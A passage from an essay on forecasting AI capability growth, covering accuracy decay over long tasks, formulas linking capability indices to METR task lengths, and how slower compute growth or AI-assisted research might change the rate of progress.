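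Sinha and colleagues tested execution with a deliberately easy task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Among Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer, with no obvious sign of diminishing returns. Each family had at most four sizes, though, so Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law.

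Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped as that share increased, so mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well with long error-free histories, but mistakes in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

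A further experiment measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps were independent, accuracy per step would be 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would correspond to an 18-fold difference in task length.

Real tasks fit the formula less well. On METR tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were a coin flip, GPT-5 would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from something specific to the task, such as a skill the model lacks, rather than from random slips that build up over longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary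 but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### The same progress on three scales

Ho and colleagues published a formula that converts their capability estimates into METR's task length:

$$\text{task length in minutes} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

Suppose capability C rises by 0.55 a year, the rate found at the frontier. The table shows this rise as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, by a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 3, and by task length.

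| Year | Capability C | Index score | Benchmark accuracy | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 111 | 50.0% | 25 seconds |
| 1 | 1.55 | 124 | 83.9% | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 2.10 | 137 | 96.4% | 24 minutes |
| 3 | 2.65 | 150 | 99.3% | 3 hours |
| 4 | 3.20 | 163 | 99.9% | 23 hours |

In the last year, accuracy rises by 0.6 points, the index by 13 points and task length by 20 hours. The same progress could look like stagnation, steady growth or explosive growth, depending on the measure.

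The formula has held up surprisingly well. It converts GPT-6 Astra's index score, first 166 and later 169, to between 36 and 57 hours, which is close to the reported task length of a work week. However, this isn't a clean test of the formula, because the index now includes METR's results and Epoch AI has revised its method.

However, increasing task length by the same ratio isn't always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fit a flexible curve to the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. The flat stretch can't explain why task length has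 kept growing quickly since then.

Long benchmark tasks don't translate directly into long stretches of ordinary work either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths converted from the index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the converted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The conversion multiplies each Llama family's slope, k, by 3.69 to get the exponent relating task length to compute. Ten times the compute then makes the tasks a model can complete 5.5 times longer with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20, and 2.8 times longer with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. The lower figure matches the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, but that estimate isn't independent because they also used Llama 3.1.

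### Two forecasts from the same past

If compute grows by a factor of G each year and methods improve steadily, the yearly gain in capability is

$$\Delta C = k\ln G + m,$$

where m is the gain from better methods. The slope of 0.20 goes with a gain from methods of about 0.26 a year, and the slope of 0.12 with about 0.40. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the forecasts are almost identical. They separate as growth slows:

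| Yearly growth in compute | k = 0.20, m = 0.26 | k = 0.12, m = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 2.7× | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 2.1× | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| None | 0.26 | 0.40 |

If compute stops growing, the forecast with the steeper slope loses more than half of the yearly gain, while the one with the flatter slope loses less than a third. After three years, the two forecasts are 0.42 units apart, or ten index points, and their task lengths differ by a factor of nearly five. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the gap would be only about 1.4 index points.

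On this formula, anyone who thinks compute adds little at the frontier has less reason to worry about a compute slowdown, because if compute contributed little to past progress, something else must have produced it and could continue to do so. When G barely changes, past data show only the sum of the two terms, so they can't settle how much compute contributed. A slowdown would change G, which would make it one of the better tests of k.

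### If better methods also need compute

The weak point of these forecasts is that m stays the same whatever happens to compute. Researchers test new methods by training models, and with less compute they can run fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and colleagues built this into a model in which task length depends on training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A. Experiments raise A according to

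$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the return to running more of them, and β (unrelated to METR's β) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow together, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

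$$\text{growth in task length} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where γ is the return to training compute, 0.454 in their estimate. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of task length.

Under this assumption the two forecasts agree again, and the flatter slope no longer protects progress from slower compute growth. If compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the yearly gains fall from 0.41 and 0.49 to 0.28 and 0.29. If compute stops growing, progress slows steadily rather than stopping at once, because the existing chips can still run experiments.

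Diminishing returns to compute can lengthen the delay caused by slower compute growth. When Whitfill and colleagues let the return to compute decline as compute grows, the delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. In their model, better methods act like additional compute, so their returns diminish too. In the simple formula, methods add a fixed amount of capability, which diminishing returns to compute do not reduce. Whether a lower return to compute shortens or lengthens the delay therefore depends on how methods work, which cannot be inferred from any of the slopes.

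They applied the version without diminishing returns to OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in 2025, under which compute growth would slow from about 2028. The forecast date for one-month tasks at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date for 80% success became seven years later. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

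Those dates now look too late. If task length had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, models would have reached a 40-hour work week in late 2027 or early 2028, not in 2026. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that growth in task length has sped up but growth in compute hasn't. This is also a problem for the forecasting model, which ties the two together.

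AI systems that do research could be part of the explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

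Davidson takes the doubling as evidence that a shortage of compute does not yet cancel out the benefit of more research labour. But compute could still become the limit later. The value of some methods may also be visible only in large training runs, as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and extra researchers couldn't replace those runs.

Whitfill and colleagues also considered a version with human researchers. If the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff is estimated to, halving compute growth cuts growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. AI could make the effective workforce grow much faster, but even if it tripled every year while all compute stayed fixed, their formula would give task-length growth of only about 1.4-fold a year in the long run. The formula assumes that labour can replace compute only to a limited extent, which is the point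 in dispute.

### Whether compute growth is slowing

The evidence on recent compute growth is thin. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate is still fivefold a year for frontier language models. The record for a single model has risen more slowly, but this comparison uses only two models, which can't establish a slowdown. The record rose from about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a 45-fold increase in three and a half years, or about threefold a year. The uncertainty in GPT-4's figure widens this to between 2.4-fold and 3.9-fold a year, before counting the uncertainty in Astra's.

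The largest training run may also be the wrong thing to track. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute, and a company could hold its biggest run steady while spending far more on experiments. Something similar could happen around 2027, when Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a limit on their length. Longer runs have supplied a third of the growth in training compute, and without that contribution growth would fall from 4.5-fold a year to about 2.7-fold. The number of chips could keep rising as before, so developers wouldn't have to cut back on experiments. In that case the simple formula is a reasonable guide, and the yearly gain would fall from 0.56 to 0.46 with the steeper slope and from 0.58 to 0.52 with the flatter one.
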